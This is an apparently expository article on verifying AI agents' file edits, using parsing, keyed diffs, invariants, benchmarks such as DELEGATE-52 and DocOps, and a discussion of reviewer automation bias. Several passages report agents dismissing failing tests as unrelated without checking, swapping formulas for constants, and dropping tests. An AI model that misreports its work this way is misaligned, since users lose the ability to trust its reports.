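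*Context-Instrumental Data Distillation for Kubernetes Manifest Generation* (2026) uses much the same sequence to filter model-written configuration files for Kubernetes, a system that runs software across many machines. The filter parses the YAML, checks fields and types against a schema, and then checks some of the references. One rule tests whether the labels a network service is set to select match the labels on the programs it should send traffic to. A file with mismatched labels can pass the syntax and schema checks, but the traffic will not reach those programs. The filter then applies security rules but never submits the files to a Kubernetes server, so it does not reach the fifth level.

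The fifth level can change the result for many files. Terraform, a program that sets up cloud services from configuration files, has one command that validates the files and another that plans the resulting changes. In *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (2026), 435 of GPT-5.4's 510 configurations passed validation, but only 318 of those could be planned. Across the seven models tested, 346 of the 413 planning failures came from a variable without a value. A good configuration may leave such values for the user to supply, so many of these failures could reflect the test setup. A check at this level should use the same inputs the file will have in practice.

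Planning can't catch everything either. *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (2025) gives the example of a template that refers to an outdated disk image for a cloud server. It passes the static checks and fails only when someone deploys it. For the expense file, the nearest equivalent to deployment is importing it into a test copy of the accounting program.

### Formats that hide a missing end

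A file that has lost its end fails to parse only if the format requires something there. Some formats do, but many don't:

| Format | Where the cut falls | Result |
|---|---|---|
| JSON object or list | Anywhere before the final bracket | Fails, because a bracket is still open |
| XML | Anywhere before the final closing tag | Fails, because an element is still open |
| Word or Excel file | Partway through | Fails, because the archive's table of contents comes last |
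| CSV | Between rows | Parses |
| JSON Lines (one object per line) | Between lines | Parses |
| YAML | Between entries, and often inside a value | Parses |
| Python | Between functions | Parses |
| Markdown | Anywhere | Parses |

Truncating a YAML file can change a value and still leave the file valid. If a file ends with `limit: 500` and loses its last character, the limit becomes 50.

A JSON parser can detect that a file was cut off, whether the reply hit the output limit or the text was truncated after the model composed it, because the closing bracket will be missing. But if an agent leaves out 300 records and then closes the list properly, the JSON is still valid, so parsing won't detect the omission. Likewise, an Excel library will write a complete archive containing only the remaining 900 rows.

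If a format has no required ending, the harness can ask the agent to end its payload with an agreed marker. The harness then checks for the marker and removes it before writing the file. This would detect a payload cut short in transit, but not rows the model had skipped, because the model would still add the marker.

### Parsers that repair damage

Parsers that accept broken input and guess what it should have been are useful for reading a model's reply but dangerous for checking a file. *Grammar-Aware Literate Generative Mathematical Programming with Compiler-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes SyntAGM, a system in which a language model returns mathematical models as JSON. If the reply has no marked code block, the parser takes the first balanced pair of braces and discards the text around it. If the same parser were used to validate files, it would approve one that began with "Here is the updated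 version:", but the program that needed the file would probably reject it. The parser would also ignore a second object after the first.

Ordinary libraries can be just as forgiving:

- Python's JSON module accepts an object that contains the same key twice and keeps only the last value. The JSON validator in Agyemang and colleagues' Resilient Write calls this module, so it should accept such objects too.
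- Python's CSV reader accepts an unclosed quotation mark by default and may merge all the rows after it into one field.
- The data-analysis library pandas fills in the missing fields of a short row with blanks.

A validator should run in strict mode where one exists and report every repair it makes. Using the same parser as the program that will read the file also helps, because one parser can accept a file that another rejects.

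### Valid files with missing content

The rules of a format describe every acceptable expense file, and a file with 900 rows is one of them. The schema and reference check above give these results for the five failures:

| Failure | Decoding and parsing | Schema | References |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. No write | Pass | Pass, if the old categories are allowed | Pass |
| B. Last 300 rows gone | Pass | Pass | Pass |
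| C. One row gone | Pass | Pass | Caught if a refund refers to the missing row |
| D. 800.00 instead of 200.00 | Pass | Caught, because the limit is 500 | Pass |
| E. Wrong path | Pass | Pass, if the old categories are allowed | Pass |

The schema catches failure D only because of the limit. If the agent had written 300.00, the error would have passed. A lower limit would catch more of these mistakes but would also reject more genuine expenses, so the limit should come from the company's spending rules where possible.

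Checking references often misses lost rows. If 60 of the 1,200 expenses have a refund, losing one random row has a 5 percent chance of leaving a refund without its original expense. If the rows are in date order, the check misses failure B completely. Each refund comes after the expense it refers to, so every refund in the first 900 rows refers to an expense that is also in those rows.

*IaC Generation with LLMs* (2025) found the same limit in cloud configurations, which could pass validation but lack an entire resource that the user needed. Incomplete files accounted for 28.6 percent of the errors against the user's intent. They also accounted for 26.5 percent of the technical errors, but in those cases the schema required the missing element.

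### Office documents that open normally

Word, Excel and PowerPoint files contain much that a reader doesn't see. Suppose an Excel workbook lists expenses with a total at the bottom, and an agent replaces the total's formula with its current result. The workbook opens and the total is right, but it will stay the same when someone corrects an amount. A script can do this to every formula at once. Python's openpyxl library can load a workbook's results instead of its formulas, and saving a workbook loaded that way discards the formulas.

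*DocOps* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 210 tasks with Excel, Word, PowerPoint and PDF files. The tasks included 50 single edits, 40 combinations of edits in one file, 60 longer workflows in one document and 60 that drew on several documents. The researchers built the files for the benchmark and based most of the tasks on requests posted online and on published workflows.

A separate program graded each result by inspecting the file's internal structure, its required text and selected parts that should not have changed. In one Excel task, it required two cells to contain suitable formulas that gave the correct totals, so a typed number failed even if it was correct. In a PowerPoint task, it required a real table, so text boxes arranged to look like one did not count.

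The best combination, GPT-5.5 in the Codex harness with written guidance on each format, passed 67 percent of the tasks. Averaged across its harnesses, GPT-5.5 passed 73 percent of the single edits but only 24 percent of the tasks with several documents. OpenAI has released stronger models since, so these scores probably understate what current agents can do.

Across all the models and harnesses, agents' pass rates fell most steeply for Excel, from 43 percent on tasks that combined a few edits to 6 percent on longer workflows. For PDFs, they fell from 39 to 23 percent. Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference to how closely the parts of a file depend on each other. Moving a PDF page leaves the other pages intact, whereas a mistake in one Excel cell can spread through the formulas that refer to it.

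They describe three main kinds of failure:

- The agent loses track of the document during a long task. In one PDF, each local edit looked reasonable, but the final file still had outdated or misplaced pages.
- The agent accepts a plausible result without checking how the file produces it, as when a number stands in for a formula. This was the most common kind.
- The agent makes the requested edit but damages the document's structure, for example by breaking formulas, styles, heading levels, tables or bookmarks.

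An agent that checks its work by reading the visible text can miss all of these except, perhaps, the misplaced pages.

The grader was fairly reliable. A human reviewer agreed with 122 of 128 sampled decisions, and the grader caught 174 of 180 errors that the researchers had planted. In one of the three results it wrongly passed, the agent had put the slides in the right order but also changed the presentation's dimensions, which nobody had written a check for. Rules that name particular things to preserve will always miss changes to things they don't name.

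### Returning errors to the agent

Structural checks can also run while the agent is working, so it can repair a broken file before continuing. *SWE-agent* (2024), an early experiment with this, gave GPT-4 Turbo an edit command with a built-in linter, a program that looks for errors in code without running it. If an edit introduced a serious error, the harness discarded the edit, showed the agent the problem and prompted it to try again.

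With the linter, the agent solved 54 of 300 programming tasks (18 percent), compared with 45 (15 percent) without it. A difference of nine tasks could easily be partly due to chance. A stronger reason to catch errors early is that they tended to lead to more errors. An edit had a 90.5 percent chance of eventually succeeding, but after one failed attempt the chance fell to 57.2 percent.

Newer studies suggest that the wording of the error message matters. In one experiment with SyntAGM, GPT-5.4-mini had to write 80 models in an unfamiliar language, with no grammar reference or examples and at most five attempts each. It solved 10 percent when the compiler returned only "Syntax error", 11 percent when the compiler added the line number, and 31 percent when the compiler also explained the problem and how to fix it.

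That explanation reduced compilation failures by 38.7 percentage points but raised correct answers by only 21.2. Syntax feedback helps an agent produce a valid file, but in this experiment nearly half of the additional valid files contained models that failed when run or gave the wrong answer.

*LH-Bench* (2026) had agents turn visual designs into working web pages. The agents recovered from more than 85 percent of errors that came with structured, compiler-style messages, but from only 17 percent of those with ambiguous configuration signals. *From LLMs to Agents in Programming* (2026) found that giving models a compiler cut the number of faulty programs from 948 to 334. Undefined references and syntax errors, which a compiler reports directly, fell by 87 percent and 75 percent respectively.

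Agents often don't run such checks on their own. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, found that agents followed only 6 to 14 percent of their editing turns with a recognisable check before the next edit or the end of the run. According to *Trellis* (2026), 24 to 37 percent of agents' attempts at a patch introduced a compiler error, and 30 to 74 percent of those attempts still had one at the end. In some of these, the agent never compiled the file after breaking it.

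Many harnesses now run the check automatically. Fan and colleagues' harness examines each Python file after an edit and adds any errors to the tool's reply. They didn't measure the effect of this feature on its own. Their strongest Nemotron model solved more tasks with only a shell, where the automatic check did not run, so capable models may not depend on it. *openJiuwen* (2026) describes a harness that returns type errors and other findings from a code editor's analysis tools. The harness limits how many findings the agent sees, so a short list may be incomplete.

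Agents can also ignore the errors they receive. In *Failure as a Process* (2026), agents responded to at least one error signal in 92 percent of successful runs and in 37 percent of failed runs before recovery became impossible. Harder tasks may explain part of this gap. Discarding invalid edits, as SWE-agent did, keeps the file valid even if the agent ignores the error message. However, some changes need two edits and leave the file invalid in between. For these changes, the harness can allow the intermediate version and require a valid file at the end.

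### Tests and builds

For program code, the fifth level means building and running the program. A build shows that the included files parse and that many of their references resolve, and tests show how the program behaves in particular cases. Both can miss lost content. The build still succeeds if an agent deletes a function that nothing calls. If a rewrite drops 15 of the 40 tests in a file, the other 25 can all pass, and the agent can truthfully report that no tests failed.

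If the agent misreads the task, the tests it writes can also contain the same mistake. Suppose the user asks it to move client dinners from Travel to Entertainment, and the agent thinks this means all dinners. It moves them all, then writes a test that checks that no dinner remains under Travel, and the test passes.

In *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a passing test run by a coding agent on its own work gave the user very little evidence that the work was correct. Ten agents, including ones based on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, each built 73 software features in stages, without seeing the results of the hidden tests that graded them. The new behaviour passed the hidden tests in 52.7 percent of stages where the agent's last test of its own work had passed, and in 45.2 percent of stages where that test had failed.

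Thorough tests were only slightly better. When the agent's checks covered every requirement, 54.9 percent of stages passed. The researchers examined 239 stages that began from sound code, had such checks and ended with a passing test, but failed the hidden tests. Wrong logic or a misread specification caused 54 percent of these failures. In a separate look at 60 stages, the first hidden-test expectation that the agent failed to meet was stated outright in a specification in 34 cases and could be worked out from the available material in the other 26.

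Agents also dismissed a failing test as old or unrelated in 321 of the 367 stages that ended with one. They had first run the same test on the code from the start of the stage in only 23 of those 321. A user who has a copy of that earlier code can check the agent's claim by running the test on it.

When a model writes both the code and its tests, repeated testing doesn't necessarily correct a mistake they share. *TDD-Agent* (2026) describes a system in which a model writes tests, runs them and revises both the tests and the code. In most of its failures, the final code passed the model's own tests but failed the independent ones. Writing more tests may not help much either. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) examined tests that agents wrote while repairing software. According to the review *Beyond Code Generation* (2026), it found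 that prompting agents to write more or fewer tests made no significant difference to the outcome. Many of those tests displayed values for the agent to look at instead of requiring a particular result.

Real use is a better check than agent-written tests. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) includes an agent-written version of `make`, a standard tool for building software. The program passed all its agent-written tests but could at first build little more than a simple C program. Trying it on real software exposed missing features that took about another week to add. Where the documentation was ambiguous, a person could run the same input through the original tool and compare the results.

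A second model can also supply tests the first one omitted. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a separate critic received the task and could run checks on the agent's files but not change them. Adding the critic raised average accuracy on Terminal-Bench by 5.9 to 9.5 percentage points and increased cost by 13 to 25 percent. In one task, an agent wrote a search pattern for log entries, tested it and declared the work finished. The critic tried an entry with the date before the network address, which the pattern missed, and the agent corrected the pattern.

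## Checking that nothing else in the file changed

Structural validation looks only at the new file, so seeing what changed requires a comparison with the baseline. For a plain text file, the standard `diff` command may be enough. Given the baseline and a correctly edited expense file, it prints the 12 old rows and their 12 replacements. In failure B it also prints the 300 lost rows, and in failure C the one lost row. In failure D it prints a thirteenth pair, with 200.00 in the old row and 800.00 in the new one.

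`diff` compares lines of text, and a program can save the same data as different text. If the agent's script sorts the rows or puts quotation marks around every field, `diff` prints hundreds of harmless changes, and a reviewer can easily overlook one lost row among them.

### Matching records by key

A more reliable comparison parses both files and matches their records by key, which is a field or combination of fields that identifies each record. In the expense file, the key is the ID:

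```
import csv

def load(path):
    records = {}
    with open(path, newline="", encoding="utf-8") as f:
        for row in csv.DictReader(f, strict=True):
            if row["id"] in records:
                raise ValueError("duplicate ID " + row["id"])
            records[row["id"]] = row
    return records

old = load("/var/audit/expenses.csv")
new = load("/home/ana/expenses.csv")

print("removed:", sorted(old.keys() - new.keys()))
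print("added:", sorted(new.keys() - old.keys()))
for key in old.keys() & new.keys():
    for field in old[key].keys() | new[key].keys():
        before, after = old[key].get(field), new[key].get(field)
        if before != after:
            print(key, field, before, "->", after)
```

The script prints the IDs that disappeared, the IDs that are new, and every field that differs between records with the same ID. It stops if an ID occurs twice in one file, because a Python dictionary keeps only one record per key and would hide the duplicate. It ignores row order, so if the order matters, the user should also compare the two sequences of IDs.

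A row's position is a poor key because if row 640 disappears, every later row moves up by one, and the script compares 560 rows with the wrong ones. In a file without IDs, the date, description and amount together may identify most expenses. Two identical taxi rides would still share a key, so the script would have to count how often each combination occurs. Because the amount is part of the key, a changed amount would still show up, but as one expense removed and another added.

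The comparison covers only what the parser reads. Wu and Wu (2026), in *The Last Mile Is the File*, tested three commercial agents on 170 edits to spreadsheets, presentations and documents. OpenAI's Codex, running a model labelled gpt-6-sol, made the requested change correctly in all 50 of the easiest tasks, but in eight of the workbooks a hidden sheet had become visible. A script that compares only cell values would miss this, so for a workbook it should also compare the sheets' properties and the formulas. Comments in a configuration file also need checking, because many parsers discard them.

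The user also has to decide when two values count as equal. The script above compares text, so it reports a change from 200.00 to 200.0. Such a strict comparison is usually right for fields the agent had no reason to touch, but it can reject good work where the agent was supposed to enter a new value. In one of Wu and Wu's tasks, Codex put the exact approved electricity total, 20,075,477 megawatt-hours, into a chart. The automatic check rejected it because the reference answer was a rounded figure 23 megawatt-hours higher. For money, comparing amounts in whole cents avoids most such problems.

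### Deciding which differences to allow

Before the agent starts, the user should write down a rule for accepting or rejecting the script's list of differences. In the expense task, both files must contain the same IDs, and exactly 12 records must differ, only in the category. This rule also exposes failures A and E, in which no record in the original file differs.

Software can enforce such a rule before an edit takes effect. *RevGuard* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that ties every edit to a contract. The contract specifies the version of the document, the files the agent may write, the maximum number of changed lines, and exact fragments that must remain. In one example, an agent that has to change a paper's title may change at most two lines of one file and must keep the author's name and two section labels. Users rarely write such contracts, so one language model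 drafts the contract from the user's instruction and a second can review it. The agent can't loosen the contract after proposing an edit.

The researchers planted a fault in every task to see whether it would reach the document. None did in 360 runs under contracts, but two simpler ways of applying patches let through 132 and 120 faults in 180 runs each. The researchers also tried Git's three-way merge, which combines two sets of changes to a common original and reports a conflict only where they collide. It therefore accepts an unwanted deletion if nobody else edited the same lines. Git merged 176 of 180 edits without a conflict and let through 123 faults. These counts measure what each method catches, not how often agents cause such faults. They come from small edits to LaTeX documents by small models.

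This kind of contract takes less work than a keyed comparison but is weaker. If a replaced line counts as one line removed and one added, the limit for the expense file would be 24 changed lines. An agent that corrected only 11 rows and miscopied an amount in another would stay within that limit. The list of fragments covers only the text that someone thought to include.

Contracts can also be too strict. The agents completed 44 of 48 edits under contracts written by the researchers and 46 of 48 under those written by models. That gap is too small to mean much, but Chen and colleagues attribute one failure to a contract so strict that the agent had to abandon a valid edit.

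The rule should therefore also cover changes that follow from the request. One of Wu and Wu's tasks redefined a late flight as one delayed by 15 minutes or more. The agent changed the definition, but the summary and the timeline still described a flight with a 15-minute delay as on time. A rule that allowed changes only to the definition would have approved this result and rejected a complete edit.

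### Counts and totals

An invariant is a property that the edit must not change, such as the number of records. Invariants are quick to compute, and the user can store them as a few numbers without keeping a second copy of a large or confidential file. They also work when an agent converts a file to another format, as long as a program can compute the same property from both versions.

Two invariants are enough to catch B, C and D in the expense example:

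| Failure | Number of rows | Total of the amounts | Keyed comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. No write | Missed | Missed | Caught, because 12 expected changes are missing |
| B. Last 300 rows gone | Caught, 900 rows | Caught, unless the lost amounts add up to zero | Caught, 300 IDs removed |
| C. One row gone | Caught, 1,199 rows | Caught, unless the lost amount is zero | Caught, one ID removed |
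| D. One digit wrong | Missed | Caught, 600.00 too high | Caught, with the row and both amounts |
| E. Wrong path | Missed | Missed | Caught, for the same reason as A |

Accountants call a sum used in this way a control total. A mismatch shows that something is wrong but not where, so the user still needs the keyed comparison to find the row. The program should add the amounts in whole cents, because ordinary floating-point arithmetic can produce slightly different sums when the rows are in a different order.

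Every invariant has a blind spot, and a second invariant can often cover it:

| Invariant | What it misses | What would catch that |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rows | One row lost and another duplicated | List of IDs |
| Total of the amounts | Two amounts that changed places | Separate totals for each month or employee |
| List of IDs | Any change inside a row | Totals, or a hash of the other columns |
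| Number of headings in a document | A heading whose text has gone | Word count for each section |
| Number of links | A link that now leads elsewhere | List of link addresses |
| List of link addresses | A link attached to the wrong sentence | List of addresses with their link text |
| Results of a workbook's formulas | A formula replaced by its current result | List of formulas |

The strongest simple invariant for the expense file is a hash of everything except the category column. A program parses the file, sorts the rows by ID, drops the categories and hashes the rest. The hash must be the same before and after the edit, so comparing the two hashes will reveal B, C and D, as well as swapped amounts and altered dates. The comparison misses only mistakes in the categories. To check for those, the user can count how many rows changed category.

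Some tasks change a total by a predictable amount. If the agent converts all the expenses to another currency, the new total should be the old one multiplied by the exchange rate, apart from rounding. Rounding 1,200 amounts to the nearest cent can shift the total by up to 6.00 (1,200 × 0.005), and the check must allow for that, so it would miss a single error of a few euros. A keyed comparison that converts each amount separately needs an allowance of only half a cent per row.

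One useful check for a workbook is whether its results still update when the data changes. In another of Wu and Wu's tasks, an agent's workbook showed the right average but failed a test that changed the source data and checked whether the average updated. The person running the agent reported that the agent had replaced the AVERAGE formula with a constant. Anyone can run the same test on a scratch copy by changing one input and checking whether the cells that depend on it update.

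### How a bookmark clean-up lost 196 links

*What My Checks Missed After an AI Agent Deleted 474 Files* is a first-hand account of a preservation check that passed when it should have failed. The user had asked an agent to tidy a folder of personal notes. The agent collected the bookmarks in a CSV file and deleted 474 files. The user found no discrepancies when they counted the deletions in Git, opened four files that the agent had kept, and compared about eight rows of the CSV with the notes they came from.

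Later that night, a separately written program extracted the links again and found more. The agent's converter had taken only the first link from each note, and 90 notes contained more than one. The corrected file grew from 723 rows to 919, so the first version had lacked 21 percent of the links. The missing links could be recovered only because the deleted notes were still in Git.

Each of the user's checks was accurate, but none started from the full list of links in the old notes. The deletion count covered files rather than links, and the sampled rows all happened to come from notes with a single link. The deeper problem was that the user chose the sample from the output, where a missing link has no row.

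Sampling from the baseline is better, but it works only for widespread damage. If the user picks eight random rows from the old expense file and looks for them in the new one, they have about a 90 percent chance of noticing failure B (1 − 0.75⁸). For failure C, the chance is 8 in 1,200, or less than 1 percent. Software can look up all 1,200 rows almost as easily as eight, so there is little reason to sample when the records have a key.

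The author later built a small exercise with five invented notes to show what the comparison should have covered. One faulty version of the output drops one of two notes that contain the same link, so a list of distinct links still looks complete. Using the note and the link together as the key fixes this. A second version replaces a correct link with a wrong one, which leaves every count unchanged. A third keeps all the links but drops an instruction to use the covered entrance when it rains. The checker rejects all three because it compares the output with a complete list of expected note-and-link pairs and with the full text of the notes worth keeping. The author wrote that list by hand, so a mistake in the converter can't also appear in the expected answer.

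### Reversible round trips

Some tasks change so much of a file that it is hard to list the allowed differences. Suppose an agent has to split the expense file into one file per category, each with a heading and a subtotal. There is no correct version to compare the new files with, but the task is reversible, so if the agent merges them back into one file, it should match the original.

A model M turns the original s into t = M(s, forward instruction), then turns t into ŝ = M(t, reverse instruction). A similarity score between 0 and 1 compares s with ŝ, and a perfect model scores 1. The forward edit must not destroy information that the reverse edit needs. For example, splitting the file loses the original order of the rows, so the forward instruction must require a record of it.

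A model that ignores both instructions returns the original file and scores 1, so a high score doesn't prove that the forward edit was right. If the score is low, the error could be in either step. A round trip in which the model does both steps is therefore better for testing whether a model can handle a kind of task than for approving a particular file.

To check a particular file, the user can replace the reverse step with a short script that joins the category files, skips the headings and subtotals, and compares the rows with the baseline by ID. Any difference must come from the agent's edit or a bug in the script. Running the script on a small example split by hand should reveal such a bug.

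### DELEGATE-52

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, April 2026) uses chains of round trips to measure how well language models preserve documents. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 kinds of document, including accounting ledgers, recipes, music notation, crystallography files and Python code. The documents are real and 2,000 to 5,000 tokens long, and the model also receives related files that it doesn't need for the task.

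Each document comes with 5 to 10 reversible edits. The model makes one edit, undoes it in a new session with no memory of the first, and starts the next edit from the resulting document. Ten round trips make 20 interactions. A parser written for each kind of document then scores how closely the result matches the original. The researchers tested these parsers by deleting parts of documents. Removing a quarter of a document's blocks, for example, had to reduce the score to 0.75 or less.

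They tested 19 models. After 20 interactions, the best three (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) had degraded an average of 25 percent of the content, and the others did worse. The researchers repeated the test on four OpenAI models with a basic set of tools, and all four did worse with the tools than without:

| Model | Score after 2 interactions | After 20 | After 20, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
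| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 68.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7 | 66.1 | 63.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 90.8 | 60.5 | 52.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 88.9 | 49.5 | 40.4 |

Models could read, write and delete whole files and run Python, but they had no dedicated tool for making targeted edits or comparing a file with the original. The result therefore shows that file access alone doesn't preserve content, but not how an agent would do with a better editor and a check after each step.

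Scores fell more on larger documents. After 20 interactions, GPT-5.4 scored 91 on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 60 on documents of about 10,000. The expense file, at 24,000 tokens, is larger than any document in the test. Removing the unneeded files raised GPT-5.4's score from 71.5 to 77.8, which suggests that it helps to give an agent only the files it needs.

Python files were the main exception, with an average loss of less than 1 percent. This doesn't mean that an agent can safely edit any document by running a Python script, since the models with tools could do that and did no better.

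### Rare but large losses

Most of the damage to documents came from a few bad steps, although the averages make it look gradual. Laban and colleagues defined a critical failure as a round trip that lowers the score by at least 10 points. These failures caused at least 80 percent of the total degradation for every model. By the end, 38 percent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs had at least one critical failure, compared with 50 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 55 percent for GPT-5.4. Gemini lost an average of 19 points per run to critical failures. Since only 38 percent of its runs had any, those runs must have lost an average of about 50 points each, while the rest lost little.

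A successful trial is weak evidence that the next edit will be safe. Gemini had a critical failure in 6.5 percent of first round trips. At that rate, someone who tried it on ten separate tasks would have about an even chance of seeing no critical failures (0.935¹⁰ ≈ 0.51). The comparison with the baseline therefore has to run after every edit, and it makes sense to save a new baseline each time the result passes, so that a bad edit can be undone without losing the earlier ones.

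### Why counts may catch less of the damage from stronger models

Laban and colleagues separated deletion (missing content) from corruption (altered content) using coverage, which is the number of elements in the final document, such as ledger entries, divided by the number in the original, capped at 1. The loss from deletion is 1 − coverage, and the loss from corruption is coverage minus the similarity score. If an expense file keeps 900 of its 1,200 rows and has a similarity score of 0.70, coverage is 0.75, so deletion accounts for 0.25 of the loss and corruption for 0.05.

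Deletion made up 70 to 73 percent of the loss for the weak models GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, but only 22 to 27 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Counting records would therefore have detected most of the weak models' damage but only about a quarter of the damage from these two stronger models. File size is a less direct measure of deletion.

Counts are still useful despite these figures, because an edit can both corrupt and delete records, and a count can then still show that something is wrong. The method also understates how many records disappear. If a model drops ten expenses and invents ten others, the count stays at 1,200 and the method treats the whole loss as corruption. A list of IDs would reveal the missing expenses and any invented ones with new IDs, so it should catch noticeably more than a count with almost no extra work. Finding the remaining damage requires checking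 the values themselves, through totals, hashes or a full comparison.

General measures of similarity are a poor substitute for parser-based scores. Laban and colleagues compared several of these measures with the scores from their parsers on 9,851 results. The measures included the share of matching characters, overlap of word sequences, numerical representations of meaning (embeddings), and a language model's judgement of whether two documents were equivalent. The best measure, GPT-5.4 as a judge, had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the parser scores, where 1 means that both put the results in the same order and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. The correlation was only 0.47 among documents whose length had changed by no more than about 20 percent.

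Character matching penalised harmless format changes, while embeddings and model judges gave high scores to documents that looked right but contained serious errors. Failure D shows why, since one wrong digit in a 96,000-byte file leaves it more than 99.99 percent identical to the correct version. Any similarity threshold strict enough to reject that file would also reject the 12 corrections.

### How far the benchmark's results apply

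DELEGATE-52 attracted enough attention that its authors published a clarification by mid-May 2026. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* gives the loss for strong models as roughly 19 to 34 percent over 20 interactions. It describes the benchmark as a stress test of long sequences of edits with little human checking in between, and says the score doesn't measure whether a model completed its tasks or satisfied a user. It adds that the tool setup was simplified and that production systems can reduce the losses through verification, better orchestration and format-specific tools.

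These limits are real, and the tests of single edits support some of them. After one round trip, GPT-5.4 had lost 6 percent, not 28. It also lost less when it repeated the same edit and its reversal ten times, finishing with 87, than when it cycled through different edits on the same documents, finishing with 67. But Microsoft gives no measurements of how much production systems reduce the damage. Its clarification is therefore a reason not to apply the 25 percent figure to those systems, but it isn't evidence that their losses are small.

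The scores are also biased upward, because a half-finished edit is easier to reverse than a complete one and so can score higher. In a sample of individual steps, a model judge classed 17 percent as only partly carrying out the instruction.

The newest model in the benchmark dates from March 2026, and much stronger ones have come out since. Scores rose from 14.7 for GPT-4o to 71.5 for GPT-5.4 sixteen months later, so the losses have probably fallen further. Wu and Wu's results from September suggest that they haven't disappeared. Codex made all the requested changes in 49 of 70 medium-difficulty tasks, but in 5 of those 49 it failed a check on something that should have stayed the same. For WorkBuddy, another commercial agent, the figures were 45 and 8. No agent passed every check on any of the 50 hardest tasks. Some of the failures may be false alarms, since the checks sometimes reject acceptable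 alternatives and nobody has compared their results with human judgement. Each task also involves only one request, so these rates can't be compared with a loss over 20 interactions.

### Free prose

A report or a letter has no IDs, and an agent can reword a sentence without changing its meaning or change the meaning by altering only a few words. Prose also seems harder for models to preserve. In tests of single round trips, GPT-5.2 averaged 97 for science and engineering files but 90 for everyday documents. Files with a high share of ordinary prose tended to score lower, although the effect was small.

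When the requested edit is local, the lack of a key matters little. If the user asks for a new deadline in section 3, all the other paragraphs should stay exactly the same, and a program can test that by hashing each paragraph. For the paragraph that did change, this command marks the individual words:

```
git diff --no-index --word-diff old.md new.md
```

Errors can still remain in the passage the agent was supposed to change. In one of Wu and Wu's tasks, the agent had to revise a payment deadline. The new text correctly gave 30 days after acceptance but left out the existing condition that the invoice must be compliant. A search for the new deadline would succeed. The word-by-word comparison would mark both the condition and the old deadline as deleted, and a reader could assume both deletions were intended.

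When the agent rewrites the whole document, a word-by-word comparison is of little use because almost every paragraph differs. The user can still extract from both versions the items that should survive any rewording, such as numbers, dates, names, links and citations, and compare the lists. This comparison misses changes in how the items relate to each other. For example, "Refunds over 500 need approval" and "Refunds need approval, up to a limit of 500" contain the same number but state different rules. The user can also count short words that carry conditions, such as "not", "unless", "only" and "except". A changed count doesn't prove an error, since "unless" can become "if not", but it helps the user decide which passages to check.

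For documents where losing a condition could do serious harm, a better method starts with a list of every claim, obligation and exception in the baseline. A second model then searches the new version for each item and quotes the passage that expresses it, or reports that it found none. Software can confirm that the quoted passages occur in the new file. Like Yang and colleagues' detector, this method replaces one vague question with many specific ones. The list can be incomplete, and the model can accept a passage whose meaning is slightly different, so a person still has to compare the most important items with their quoted passages.

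## Human review of file changes

Comparing a file with its baseline produces a list of differences, which someone then has to interpret. Software can report that a dinner expense moved from Travel to Entertainment, but whether it belongs there depends on who attended. A careful reader can tell that a reworded payment clause no longer requires a compliant invoice. A person can also judge whether a difference matters. If an employee number changes from 00417 to 417, a printed list is still usable, but a payroll program that looks up the number as text won't find it.

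### How many errors reviewers find

Experienced reviewers miss a large share of errors even when their only task is to look for them. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted 48 flaws in 12 small programs and collected 72 reviews from 29 developers. The flaws included duplicated code, misleading comments and wrong logic, but nothing as obvious as a crash. Developers working without help found a median of 50 percent of the flaws in a program.

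The odds of finding a flaw were lowest in the two longest programs, which had between 258 and 528 lines depending on the language. For one of them, the odds were about an eighth of those for a short maze generator. The programs differed in more than length, so this is only weak evidence that flaws are harder to find in longer programs. Reviewers of code changes also do better when the change is small.

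In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) asked 385 participants to accept or reject a proposed revision to a piece of code. Participants accepted wrong revisions more often when the code was complex.

Both findings are reasons to show a reviewer the changed rows instead of the whole file. In failure D, the wrong amount is one of 1,200 amounts in the full expense file but one of only 13 differences from the baseline. A reviewer should find far more than half of the errors in such a short list. The exact share is uncertain because these experiments used code, and people may do better or worse with spreadsheets and prose.

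### Automation bias

Tufano and colleagues also gave some developers a review written by GPT-4 as a starting point. On average, the GPT-4 review identified 42 percent of the planted flaws. These developers found a median of 50 percent, the same as developers who started without a review, and they saved no time because they had to check each comment. They kept 89 percent of GPT-4's comments and mostly focused on the code it had commented on. Across all reviews, they commented on 371 different lines, compared with 484 for the developers who started without a review.

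In a third condition, the researchers wrote a review that listed every planted flaw and told the developers that software had produced it. Those developers usually reported all the flaws. An automated review therefore helps developers find the flaws it lists, but it draws their attention away from any it omits. Current models find more flaws than GPT-4 did, but reviewers may still neglect the places where the model found nothing.

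The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error that result from this bias. People make an error of commission when they follow wrong advice, such as by approving a category that the agent got wrong. They make an error of omission when they miss a problem that the software didn't flag.

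Errors of commission are easier to count when people record their own answer before seeing the AI's. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images before and after seeing an AI's advice. After seeing it, they corrected a mistake in 29 of 560 assessments and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 38 (7 percent). Time pressure didn't change how often these new errors occurred, but it seemed to make them larger.

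Automation bias may be weaker in people who know the work and care about the result. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used crowd workers with no stake in the task. Evidence for the bias was much weaker where experts did something close to their real job. The owner of an expense file is probably a better reviewer than a hired tester, at least while the owner is paying attention.

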